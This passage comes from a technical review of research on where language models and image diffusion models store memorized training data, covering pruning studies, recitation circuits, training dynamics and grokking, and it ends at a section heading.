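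Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts stored elsewhere in the model. In terms of the earlier toy network, an entity cell would be a relay that identifies Obama, and later layers would then supply his birthplace or his wife's name. Some cells may identify a word more than an entity. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid shared a cell, perhaps because both names end in "Madrid" and the search uses the last token. But misspellings of "Barack Obama" and translations of "Paris" mostly led to the same cell as the original, so the cells don't depend only on spelling.

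### Why reciting a passage is different

A fact is not a memorized example in the strict sense, and Dai and colleagues tested only facts with one-word answers. Reciting a 50-token suffix, however, takes 50 correct predictions in a row, most of them of different tokens.

A single neuron in an MLP layer can do only part of this, because its output vector is fixed and only the vector's scale changes from one position to the next. The neuron could directly make "Dublin" more likely, but it couldn't do the same for "Google" at one position and "privacy" at the next. At most, it could signal that the text is the newsletter sign-up form, and other components would have to supply the words.

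Recitation is also easy to disrupt. If each token in a 50-token suffix has a 0.98 probability of being correct after an ablation, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are correct is only 36%. A neuron can therefore appear to store a passage when removing that neuron just makes the model slightly less accurate on all text. The same error can affect searches for "privacy neurons", which would hold personal details such as phone numbers.

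### Image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of vectors that guides the process. An ordinary prompt gives a different picture for each random start, but a memorized prompt gives nearly the same training picture every time.

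In principle, a diffusion model could store each picture separately. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out what a model computes if it fits its training data perfectly. For a noisy picture x, the result is

−(1/σ²) × Σ wᵢ(x) (x − αxᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training picture, α and σ depend on the noise level, and the weights wᵢ(x) are largest for the training pictures that best match x. Every training picture has its own term in the sum. The proof constructs a network that approximates this formula, and its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of pictures. A network like this could give each picture its own neurons, but the proof doesn't establish that training produces such an arrangement.

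Hintersdorf and colleagues used a method called NeMo to look for neurons that hold memorized examples in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They searched the cross-attention layers, the only place where information from the prompt enters the denoising network. They focused on the value layers within these, which transform the prompt's embedding into the information passed to the image. They counted each output of a value layer as a neuron.

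NeMo quickly checks whether the model is about to copy a picture by running one denoising step from several random starts and measuring how similar the model's changes to the noise are. It counts a prompt as memorized if the similarity is above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for ordinary prompts.

The search then has two stages. In the first, NeMo switches off every neuron whose activation is more than five standard deviations from its usual value. If the similarity is still too high, it lowers the cutoff and also switches off the most active neurons in each layer until the similarity falls below the threshold. In the second, NeMo switches neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then individually, and discards from its candidates any that can stay on without bringing the memorization back.

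For prompts that reproduce a training picture exactly, the median number of selected neurons was four. For prompts that repeat only part of a picture, such as its layout, the median was 21, and about a third of these prompts involved 50 or more. For the exact copies, switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity between generated and original pictures from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers only lowered it to 0.80. Pictures for ordinary prompts stayed about as good even with as many as 750 neurons switched off.

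The neurons have little effect on ordinary pictures, but many of them are involved in more than one memorized picture. Two neurons in the first value layer were involved in 17% of the exact copies. One is associated with pictures of people, and the other with podcast covers. A neuron that many memorized pictures share can't hold all the details of each one. Hintersdorf and colleagues noted that these neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

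### Weights that memorized pictures share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, found even more sharing in another part of Stable Diffusion, its feed-forward layers. They used Wanda, a method for choosing which weights to prune, or set permanently to zero. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations that reach it. They selected weights that scored in the top 1% for a set of memorized prompts and scored higher for those prompts than for an empty prompt.

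They repeated this for ten sets of ten prompts, and the selected weights overlapped heavily. Pruning the weights found with one set also reduced copying for memorized prompts outside that set. In another test, they trained the model further on a collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. An extraction attack flagged nine of the 100 as memorized before pruning and none afterward.

This is evidence for a small shared set of weights, which is a different claim from a few neurons for each picture. The comparison with an empty prompt is also a weakness, because some of the selected weights may respond strongly to any text. The researchers chose the 1% figure as a threshold, so it doesn't measure how much of the network the memories occupy.

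### Pictures that return after pruning

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether pruned models could still produce the memorized pictures from other inputs. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the original prompt's embedding by gradient descent to make the pruned model better at recovering the memorized picture from noise. After 50 steps, they generated ten pictures from the new embedding and counted the memorized picture as recovered if at least one closely matched it.

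| Model and pruning method | Recovered with the original prompt | Recovered with an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

An embedding contains many numbers, so the adjusted embedding might itself encode the picture. To check this, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same procedure on pictures that the model had not memorized. The procedure recovered at most 2% of them, and reliably recovering an arbitrary picture took more than 500 steps. The pruned models must therefore have kept much of the information about the memorized pictures.

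When the researchers repeatedly applied NeMo to the new embeddings and pruned the additional neurons, the pictures still came back. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% did remove the pictures, but badly damaged the model's ability to generate others.

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization in these models isn't local at all. They adjusted 100 random embeddings until each produced the same memorized picture, and the embeddings ended up farther apart than they had started. The activations these embeddings caused at the first denoising step differed from each other about as much as those for prompts that produce different memorized pictures.

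The varied activations are weaker evidence than they seem. A value layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, so different embeddings usually give different activations. The researchers found similar variation in the rest of the network, but their measure combines all the neurons in a layer. If four neurons out of a thousand behaved the same way every time and the rest varied, the measure would still show a large difference.

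They also compared the weights that each pruning method selected for different embeddings of the same picture. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers, where 1 means identical selections. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the high values come largely from layers where NeMo selected nothing, which count as perfect agreement. For both methods, the overlap was similar to that between different memorized pictures. NeMo also selected no weights in three of the seven layers examined, while Wanda, which works on different weights, selected some at every depth. These disagreements make it hard to trust either method to locate a particular picture, but they don't rule out a small store that both methods miss.

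As an alternative to pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning, which trains all the model's weights. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that brought back a memorized picture, then trained the model to produce similar pictures that weren't copies from those embeddings. They mixed in ordinary training pictures to preserve the model's general ability. Afterward, adjusted embeddings recovered only 2% of the memorized pictures in v1.4 and 6% in v2.0, with no loss of image quality in v1.4. This worked much better than pruning, but it doesn't prove that the memories were distributed, because training every weight also changes whichever few might have stored the picture.

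An experiment in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* gives a little more support to the distributed view. The researchers trained a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, removed the 20% of attention heads that contributed least at low noise levels, and trained it further. The share of generated pictures that were copies fell from 73.8% to 68.6%. Removing random heads instead lowered it slightly more, to 66.9%. The choice of heads made little difference, although the method wasn't designed to find heads that memorize.

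All five researchers who developed NeMo are among Kowalczuk and colleagues, so the best-known defenders of the local view in image generators have largely abandoned it. In 2024 they remarked that the neurons only trigger the copying, which has held up better than their broader claim that single neurons can be responsible for memorizing a picture. A few neurons can be necessary for one prompt to produce a memorized picture, even when the model can produce the same picture without them.

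## The view that language models recite text through specific heads and layers

The neurons that Hintersdorf and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion seem to trigger the copying of a picture without storing it. A language model that recites a paragraph may also depend on a trigger, and attention heads are the obvious place to look for one because only they carry information from the prefix to the position where the model predicts the next token. On this view, a few heads identify the passage, and the MLP layers supply its words. Most of the evidence points to heads in the first few layers, but one group of researchers places the important ones in the last quarter of the model.

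### One paragraph in GPT-Neo

Stoehr and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 125M on 13,450 passages from the Pile, the public text collection it was trained on. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and counted how many of the next 50 it reproduced before its first mistake. It reproduced all 50 for 442 passages, including the newsletter sign-up form described earlier. They compared those passages with 12,422 others for which the model reproduced at most ten tokens before making a mistake.

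Researchers replaced one prefix token at a time with a random one to see which parts of the prefix matter. In the sign-up form, replacing the word "email", which comes about 20 tokens before the suffix, reduced the number of matching tokens by 45. The model's output was still coherent and described the newsletter in other words.

Memorized text is usually less fragile than this. A single replacement shortened the match by an average of about 12 tokens across 50 memorized passages. In passages the model had not memorized, it shortened the match with the model's own original continuation by about 33 tokens. Ordinary text can often continue in several about equally likely ways, so a small change is enough to switch between them.

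The prefix still has to roughly match the original text. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained a model with 3 billion weights to fill gaps in text, using book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. When they swapped the text before a gap for an unrelated excerpt, the model recalled almost nothing. Swapping the text after the gap reduced recall less.

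Stoehr and colleagues then compared the gradients for memorized passages with those for the others. Memorized passages have smaller gradients in every layer, because the model already predicts them well, but a larger share of their total gradient is in the lower layers. The lower six of the 12 layers account for about 59% of the total for memorized passages, compared with 29% for the others. Stoehr and colleagues describe the lower-layer gradients inconsistently, as larger for memorized passages in the main text but smaller in a figure caption, and the caption matches the layer-by-layer totals.

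The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It determines what that head copies from the tokens it attends to. (Stoehr and colleagues count from zero, so this is the third head in the second layer.) In the sign-up form, the head attends to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attend to punctuation and common words. Across 1,000 passages, the head's attention to prefix tokens correlated at −0.97 with how common those tokens were. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a passage by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. This would explain why changing "email" disrupted the recitation so much.

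However, only about 3% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' collection were memorized, so the head must attend to rare words in nearly any text. Rare words strongly indicate a text's topic, and a head that passes them on would be useful even in a model that never recited anything. The head therefore looks more like the relay in the earlier toy network than a store. Stoehr and colleagues also didn't ablate the head to see whether recitation stopped, and when they patched activations between intact and altered prefixes, other components appeared important.

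### Training only the high-gradient weights

Stoehr and colleagues did test whether their gradients identified useful weights to change. They trained the model to minimize

−(loss on a memorized passage) + (change in the model's predictions on other passages)

The first term makes the memorized passage less likely, and the second, a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), discourages changes elsewhere. They trained for ten steps, changing all the weights, the 0.1% with the largest gradients, or a random 0.1%. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that still matched the model's original output.

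| Weights changed | Memorized passages | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 |
| 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.75 | 45.84 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 |

Changing only the thousandth of the weights with the largest gradients worked as well as changing all of them, and better than changing random weights. But the comparison with random weights is less informative than it looks, because Stoehr and colleagues used Adam, a training method whose first steps move every weight by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. Moving the weights with the largest gradients is therefore almost certain to change the loss more than moving the same number of random weights. The result shows that these weights are an efficient place to edit, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "stored here".

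After the training, the model still reproduced about 27 tokens of the average memorized passage before making a mistake. In a second test, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to replace each memorized suffix with a different continuation. The sparse version did worse here, with an average remaining match of 33.65 tokens, compared with 25.65 when they trained all the weights.

### Early retrieval of idioms

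Other evidence for the lower layers comes from idioms. For *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". GPT-2 medium completed 364 of them correctly.

Haviv and colleagues followed each correct answer through the model with a technique now known as the logit lens. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. For idioms the model had memorized, the answer rose quickly through the ranking of possible tokens in the early layers while its probability stayed low. In GPT-2 large, the answer started at about rank 3,000 and was near the top by layer 20, but its probability was still below 0.1. The probability then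 rose sharply to more than 0.6 by the last layer. They concluded that early layers retrieve the answer and later layers raise its probability.

The later rise in confidence probably also occurs when models predict text they haven't memorized. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, applied the logit lens to 32-token suffixes in several model families. They found that confidence rose sharply in the late layers for both memorized and unmemorized text, although the memorized tokens ended up with higher probabilities.

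To test the role of the early layers, Haviv and colleagues removed most of the output of up to three adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 medium, keeping only the ten neurons in each layer that contributed most. Whenever the removal included the first layer, the model changed its answer for all 100 idioms tested. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and removals in the upper layers rarely changed an answer.

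Removing nearly all of an early MLP layer is a drastic step, and the researchers didn't report how it affected the model's processing of ordinary text. The model may need those layers to process any sentence. An idiom, like a fact, also appears in many texts, and the test involves only one word. Early layers may well retrieve "molehill", but to recite 50 tokens the model must also keep track of its place in the passage.

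### Starting a recitation and continuing it

A model might use different components to begin a memorized passage and to continue it. When it predicts the first token of the passage, it has only the prefix, but later it can also use the part it has already recited. In a standard 3-billion-weight model that von Arx and Dieudonné trained for comparison, about 60% of the attention during a 32-token passage went to the prefix, and the rest went to earlier tokens of the passage.

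Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the components that GPT-Neo 125M uses to recite text. They treated the model as a graph whose edges carry each component's output to later components, and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of edges, that could control recitation. They started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recited perfectly when given a prefix, then shortened each prefix until the model's output departed from the training text.

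To study how a recitation starts, the researchers used sentences like one about a South Korean fencer. The training text has a period after "fencer", but the model predicts "who" when given the shortened prefix. The researchers paired this sentence with a similar one about a sprinter. The model had not memorized the sprinter sentence, but it does predict a period after it. They then copied activations from the sprinter sentence into the fencer sentence along selected edges, to find which edges would make the model predict the period.

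One experiment on how a model continues a recitation used two versions of a sentence. After "Marek is a Polish weightlifter." the model predicts "He", as in the training text, and after "Marek is a Polish weightlifter who" it predicts "competed". Copying activations from the second version into the first should stop the model from following the training text.

They scored each circuit by

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

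where b and b′ are the model's results on the two versions of the text, and m is the result when only the circuit's edges determine the outcome. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the entire difference. The smallest circuit for starting a recitation had 141 edges, 0.43% of the total, and scored 0.95. The smallest for continuing one had only 14 edges and scored 0.98.

Lasy and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other task. The 141-edge circuit for starting a recitation could also interrupt one, lowering the share of correct next tokens from 97% to about 13%, as much as copying all the activations did. The 14-edge circuit for continuing a recitation scored only 0.41 at starting one. They concluded that a circuit that starts a recitation can also maintain it, but not the reverse. The difference may be partly due to size, because a continuing circuit with 141 edges scored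 0.73 at starting a recitation.

A more serious problem is that these tests may not measure memory. The sprinter sentence leads to a period for reasons unrelated to memorization, so copying its activations can make a period more likely without retrieving any memorized text. "He" is a poor continuation after "who" in any text, so a circuit that only transmits the identity of the last word could pass the continuing test, and 14 edges might be enough for that.

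Results on other kinds of text fit this explanation. On web pages, the 14-edge circuit lowered the share of correct memorized tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%, but in the reverse direction it raised the share only from 5.2% to 23.8%. Both circuits also scored poorly when the copied activations were replaced with zeros or averages. Lasy and colleagues propose that a small circuit triggers recitation while the text itself is spread throughout the model, and that safeguards should target the trigger. Their proposal is plausible and fits the rare-token head, but these circuits are weak evidence for it.

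### Following a memory through training

All these studies examined finished models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a network account for the drop in loss on a memorized sequence during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points in training. For each model, they chose 64 memorized sequences, for which the model could correctly produce the next 32 tokens when given the first 32. Half were recited sequences, which appear more than five times in the training data, and half were recollected sequences, which appear five times or fewer. They used another 64 sequences that the model had not memorized as controls.

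Each step of training changes the weights, and part of that change comes from each example in the batch. Eichin and colleagues computed how much any one part changes the loss on a given sequence:

influence = −(sensitivity) × (update size) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the average gradient of the loss on the sequence, taken along the straight path from the old weights to the new ones. Update size is how far a given part moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine similarity between that movement and the average gradient, with the sign chosen so that positive alignment lowers the loss. For a real training step, the influences of all the parts add up exactly to the change in loss.

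Suppose a sequence has a sensitivity of 2, and training on it produces an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of 0.4. Its loss falls by 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08. If later updates from other text have the same size and an alignment of −0.05, each raises the loss by 0.01, so eight of them cancel the decrease.

Pythia-1B showed a similar pattern. For most of training, recited sequences had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates, compared with about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for the controls. But recited sequences also had a negative alignment with updates from other training data, whereas the alignment for recollected sequences stayed close to zero. Training on other text keeps weakening the model's memory of recited sequences, so they have to appear repeatedly. Recollected sequences seem to use directions in the weights that training on other text mostly doesn't change,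 which would explain why a few appearances are enough.

These numbers come from simulated updates. Pythia's developers didn't publish the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated part of it and left out momentum, the part of each step carried over from earlier ones. They also inserted the chosen sequences into a batch at each checkpoint instead of finding the steps at which the model was trained on them. The results show how the model would have responded to a sequence at each checkpoint.

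Eichin and colleagues then split the influences by layer. Memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where they also aligned most with their own updates. The erosion of recited sequences was concentrated in layers 0 to 3. Of the layer types, MLP layers had the highest alignment, about twice that of the controls. Dankers and Titov, who used a different method and studied a different kind of memorization, had also found early layers more important in most text classifiers.

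To test whether the model needs these weights, Eichin and colleagues added up each weight's influence across the 64 memorized sequences and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. They left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, because removing weights there damaged the whole model as much as it damaged recitation. In Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.002% of the remaining weights, fewer than 20,000, stopped the model from reciting any of the sequences. The loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1, so the model gave correct tokens at most about 10% less probability. Stoehr and colleagues had changed 50 times that fraction of GPT-Neo's weights without stopping recitation, although they adjusted the weights slightly rather than zeroing them.

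Most of the deleted weights were in attention layers, so the researchers also tried removing single heads from the three most promising layers. After they zeroed head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia-1B, the model could still recite only six of the 64 sequences. They report that removing a single head was enough in models with up to a billion weights, but the same search failed in models with 1.4 billion or more. This ablation was also less precise. It raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25, which means that the typical probability of a correct token fell by about a fifth. That much damage might by itself cause a mistake somewhere in a 32-token recitation.

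### Learning in MLP layers, failure in attention

The MLP layers did most of the learning, yet most of the damaging ablations were to attention. Both can happen in the earlier toy network, where a single relay selects among neurons that each hold a text. Training on a new text would mostly change the neurons, but setting the relay to zero would stop the network from reciting any of the texts.

Eichin and colleagues' ranking also favors relays, because it adds up each weight's effect across all 64 sequences. An attention weight that lowers the loss by 1 unit on every sequence, for a total of 64, would rank higher than an MLP weight that lowers it by 10 units on only one sequence. If each sequence has its own set of MLP weights, those weights can together account for most of the drop in loss and still barely appear at the top of the ranking.

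Other results from Pythia support this. Updates from one recited sequence tended to lower the loss on other recited sequences throughout training, and in roughly the first 20,000 steps this effect came mostly from attention in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues take this as a sign that many memorized sequences share a mechanism. If that is right, deleting the highest-ranked weights should also stop the model from reciting sequences not used in the ranking. Whether it does is unknown, because they ranked and tested the weights on the same 64 sequences.

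The ablation by Eichin and colleagues shows that the model needs these weights to recite. They say it shows where the memories are, which is a different claim. If a head in the first layer helps to identify almost every memorized passage, it probably holds very little of what distinguishes one passage from another.

### The case for attention in deeper layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, came to the opposite conclusion about depth. They tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models, each with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. They made every token in an attention layer attend only to itself, rather than setting the layer's output to zero, which can make a model produce gibberish. The layer still transforms each token's vector but can no longer bring in information from elsewhere in the text.

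When Menta and colleagues bypassed the attention module in any one layer in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B, the model recited much less, while its scores on standard tests of reasoning and language hardly changed. The same change in the early layers eliminated nearly all recitation, but test scores were then no better than chance. The researchers concluded that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization, while the earlier layers are responsible for general abilities.

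They also offer a mathematical argument. If D is the change in a layer's output at the last token, then

‖D‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + approximation error

Here W is a linear approximation of the MLP layer, M is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any other token's vector, and α is the share of attention that the last token already gives to itself. Later layers can amplify the change, so a disturbance in an early layer may grow before it reaches the output. This helps explain why changing early layers is so destructive, but it gives no reason to think that later layers hold memorized passages, because it applies equally to all text.

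The experiments don't establish that models recite text through specific layers. When Menta and colleagues changed all the attention layers in any one quarter of a model, exact recitation fell to nearly zero. The last quarter differed only in that the model could still do other tasks after it was changed. Small errors that would end an exact recitation may also leave the answer to a multiple-choice question unchanged. Multiple-choice scores can even hide severe damage, because changing the first layer sometimes left them high although the model could no longer write coherent text. Changes to late layers, however, left the model coherent and hardly affected how well it predicted Wikipedia articles.

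The late layers may therefore be a good place to suppress recitation, at least in smaller models. Changing a single layer had less effect in larger ones. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), pruning heads that contributed little to general language modeling reduced recitation by 44% to 94% in three models. Different selection methods pruned different heads and still reduced recitation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recitation depends on a few particular heads, and suggests that almost any small disturbance to attention can interrupt it.

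### Model, task or method

Eichin and colleagues and Menta and colleagues both gave Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights 32 tokens of training text and checked the next 32, so differences in model or task can't explain their disagreement over depth. Their texts differed somewhat, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive passages, but their methods differed much more. Eichin and colleagues looked for weights through which training had lowered the loss on memorized text, while Menta and colleagues looked for layers that they could disable without harming anything else.

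The results of Menta and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues are compatible. Both groups stopped recitation by disabling attention in early layers. Menta and colleagues disabled every head in a layer, which ruined the model, so they attributed general ability to those layers. Eichin and colleagues removed one head or a few thousand weights, and the model kept most of its ability. The early layers could contain a few weights that recitation depends on heavily and many others that the model needs for all text.

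The task matters when comparing these studies. Completing an idiom takes one word, and the circuits that Lasy and colleagues found control one token at a time, so neither result does much to explain what keeps a long recitation going. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that recall is entangled with general language modeling. It also notes that earlier attempts to locate memorized text had pointed variously to MLP layers and attention heads.

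The choice of model matters for which heads are important. Chen and colleagues compared six families of models: Pythia, StarCoder, OpenLLaMA and three generations of OLMo. They replaced one head's output at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much of a memorized suffix changed. (The formula they print counts the tokens that stay the same, which would rank the heads backward, so it is presumably a misprint.)

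In Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B, the two large models studied closely, the heads that mattered for many kinds of text were mostly in the early and middle layers. Their number fell steadily in the later layers of Pythia-12B, but OLMo2-13B had another group higher up. Important heads were distributed across layers similarly in models of the same family, with an average similarity close to 0.9 for Pythia, and less similarly in models of different families. A result from one family may therefore not hold for another.

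Larger models may use different heads for different kinds of text, which would help explain why removing a single head no longer stops most recitation in them. Chen and colleagues listed the 20% of heads that mattered most for each kind of text, such as code or legal documents. In Pythia-1B, the lists for two kinds of text overlapped by 46% on average, compared with about 11% for random lists. In Pythia-2.8B, the overlap was only 17%. But the drop was much smaller between the two OLMo1 models, from 29% to 24%, so the pattern may be partly specific to Pythia.

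Chen and colleagues measured the importance of heads only on memorized suffixes. A head that affects every kind of memorized text may affect all text, since changing any generally useful head is likely to alter at least one of 32 tokens. Testing whether a head is specific to memorized text would require the same measurements on suffixes that the model has not memorized but predicts with equal confidence.

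## The view that memorizing and generalizing are separate circuits

A network that has memorized some examples and follows a general rule on others may use a separate circuit for each job. If so, researchers should be able to remove the memories and keep the rule. Much of the evidence comes from grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. In grokking, a small network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples. Then, after much more training on the same data, it begins to get new examples right. The delay lets researchers compare a memorizing solution with a generalizing one inside a single network.

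The standard task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because 14 hours is one full turn plus two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it got few of the other pairs right until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

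### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds by studying its weights. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles. On the 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and its attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities:

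cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(60° − 30° × c). The score is 1 for the correct answer, 2, but it is still 0.87 for the wrong answers 1 and 3.

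To widen this gap, the network repeats the calculation with other angles per hour (frequencies). At 150° per hour, the correct answer again scores 1, while its neighbors, 1 and 3, score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbors and at most 1 for any other answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five key frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. These results are unusually complete evidence for a circuit, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

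### Tracking the two solutions

After finding the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues re-examined training with two measures. To see how well the rule would do alone, they computed restricted loss with only the key frequencies kept in the output scores. They also computed excluded loss on the training pairs, removing only those frequencies to see how well the network would do without the rule. Removing the five key frequencies should hardly affect a lookup table, because it should be spread over many frequencies.

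| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network learned the rule gradually, long before it did well on new pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped only during cleanup, when training removed what was left of the memorizing solution.

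These measures separate two contributions to the output, but the same weights could produce both. Excluded loss also counts everything outside the five final frequencies as memorization, including any other partial rule the network might have used earlier in training.

### Why a rule can replace a lookup table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training minimizes

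error on the training examples + α × ½ × (weight norm)²

where the weight norm is the length of the vector of all the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Their argument has five steps:

1. A lookup table and a rule can both fit the training examples, but only the rule works on new ones.
2. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce its error by making the correct scores larger. This takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages, so training favors the circuit that produces large scores from small weights.
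3. A lookup table needs more weight for each example added to the training data. A rule already handles the new example, so its cost stays the same.
4. With enough examples, the rule is therefore cheaper, and training shifts weight from the table to the rule.
5. The rule takes longer to learn, so the table appears first.

The third and fourth steps imply a critical dataset size, at which the two circuits incur the same weight decay penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule needs a squared norm of 500 and the table needs 0.5 per example. The squared norms are equal when 0.5 × D = 500, so the critical size D is 1,000 examples. With 3,800 examples, the table would need a squared norm of 1,900, so weight decay favors the rule. With 400, it would need only 200, so weight decay favors the table. Changing α multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so the critical size doesn't depend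 on the strength of weight decay.

This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network would go back to memorizing if, after grokking, it trained further on a small enough part of its data. Nobody had reported this effect, which they called ungrokking. When they tested it, accuracy on pairs outside the smaller dataset fell abruptly from 100% to near zero once that dataset was below a certain size. The size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Ungrokking differs from the forgetting often seen when networks train on new material, because the researchers only removed examples.

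They also tested the third step directly. Networks trained on random labels can only memorize, and they needed a larger weight norm to reach a given score as the dataset grew, but networks that relied on the rule did not. Near the critical dataset size, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at partial accuracy on new pairs, 83% in one case, as if both circuits had survived. The theory allowed for this but didn't require it.

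The role of weight decay in this account is less certain. Grokking sometimes occurs without it, so Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favor more efficient circuits. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites evidence that, without regularization (any method that discourages overfitting), these tasks can cause a rounding failure in the output probabilities that prevents grokking. That could explain why some networks need weight decay to grok, but not why a network that has grokked reverts when training examples are removed.

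The other weak point is the fifth step, since Varma and colleagues don't explain why the rule is slower to learn. It isn't always slower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. For each size they measured how long the model took to generalize, and how long it took to fit random labels containing the same amount of information. The time to memorize was roughly

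12 × e^(11.1 × f) epochs

where f is the fraction of the model's estimated storage capacity that the data would fill. A model that the data would fill to a tenth needs about 37 epochs, and one that it would fill to two-fifths needs about 1,000. Small models therefore memorize slowly, and many of them learned the rule without any delay, even though they had enough capacity to memorize the data. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became the faster of the two. Having room for a lookup table is thus not enough to make a network build one.

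### Sparse and dense subnetworks

None of this shows that the two circuits use different neurons. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for such a division in a simpler task called sparse parity. The input is 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, but the network has to learn which three. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

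At each point in training, the researchers removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, and recorded the smallest number that could remain without changing any prediction. Before grokking, the network needed a large share of its neurons. Afterward, it needed six in three of the runs and eight in the other two. A simple construction uses eight neurons, one for each combination of the three relevant inputs, and the researchers also found a construction that uses six. The neurons in this final group were inactive during memorization and then grew rapidly, while most of the others shrank toward zero.

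Merrill and colleagues conclude that two largely distinct subnetworks compete, and add that the dense one does more than memorize. In a transformer trained on modular addition, accuracy on new pairs was above chance even before grokking. That accuracy matched the share of new pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers, for example by using 9 + 5 to answer 5 + 9.

Grokking also has a basic limitation as evidence about memorized content. After cleanup, the network gets its training examples right by following the rule, so they are no longer memorized in the strict sense. To find out whether lasting memories stay separate from a rule, researchers need examples that the rule gets wrong.

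### Wrong sums in their own neurons

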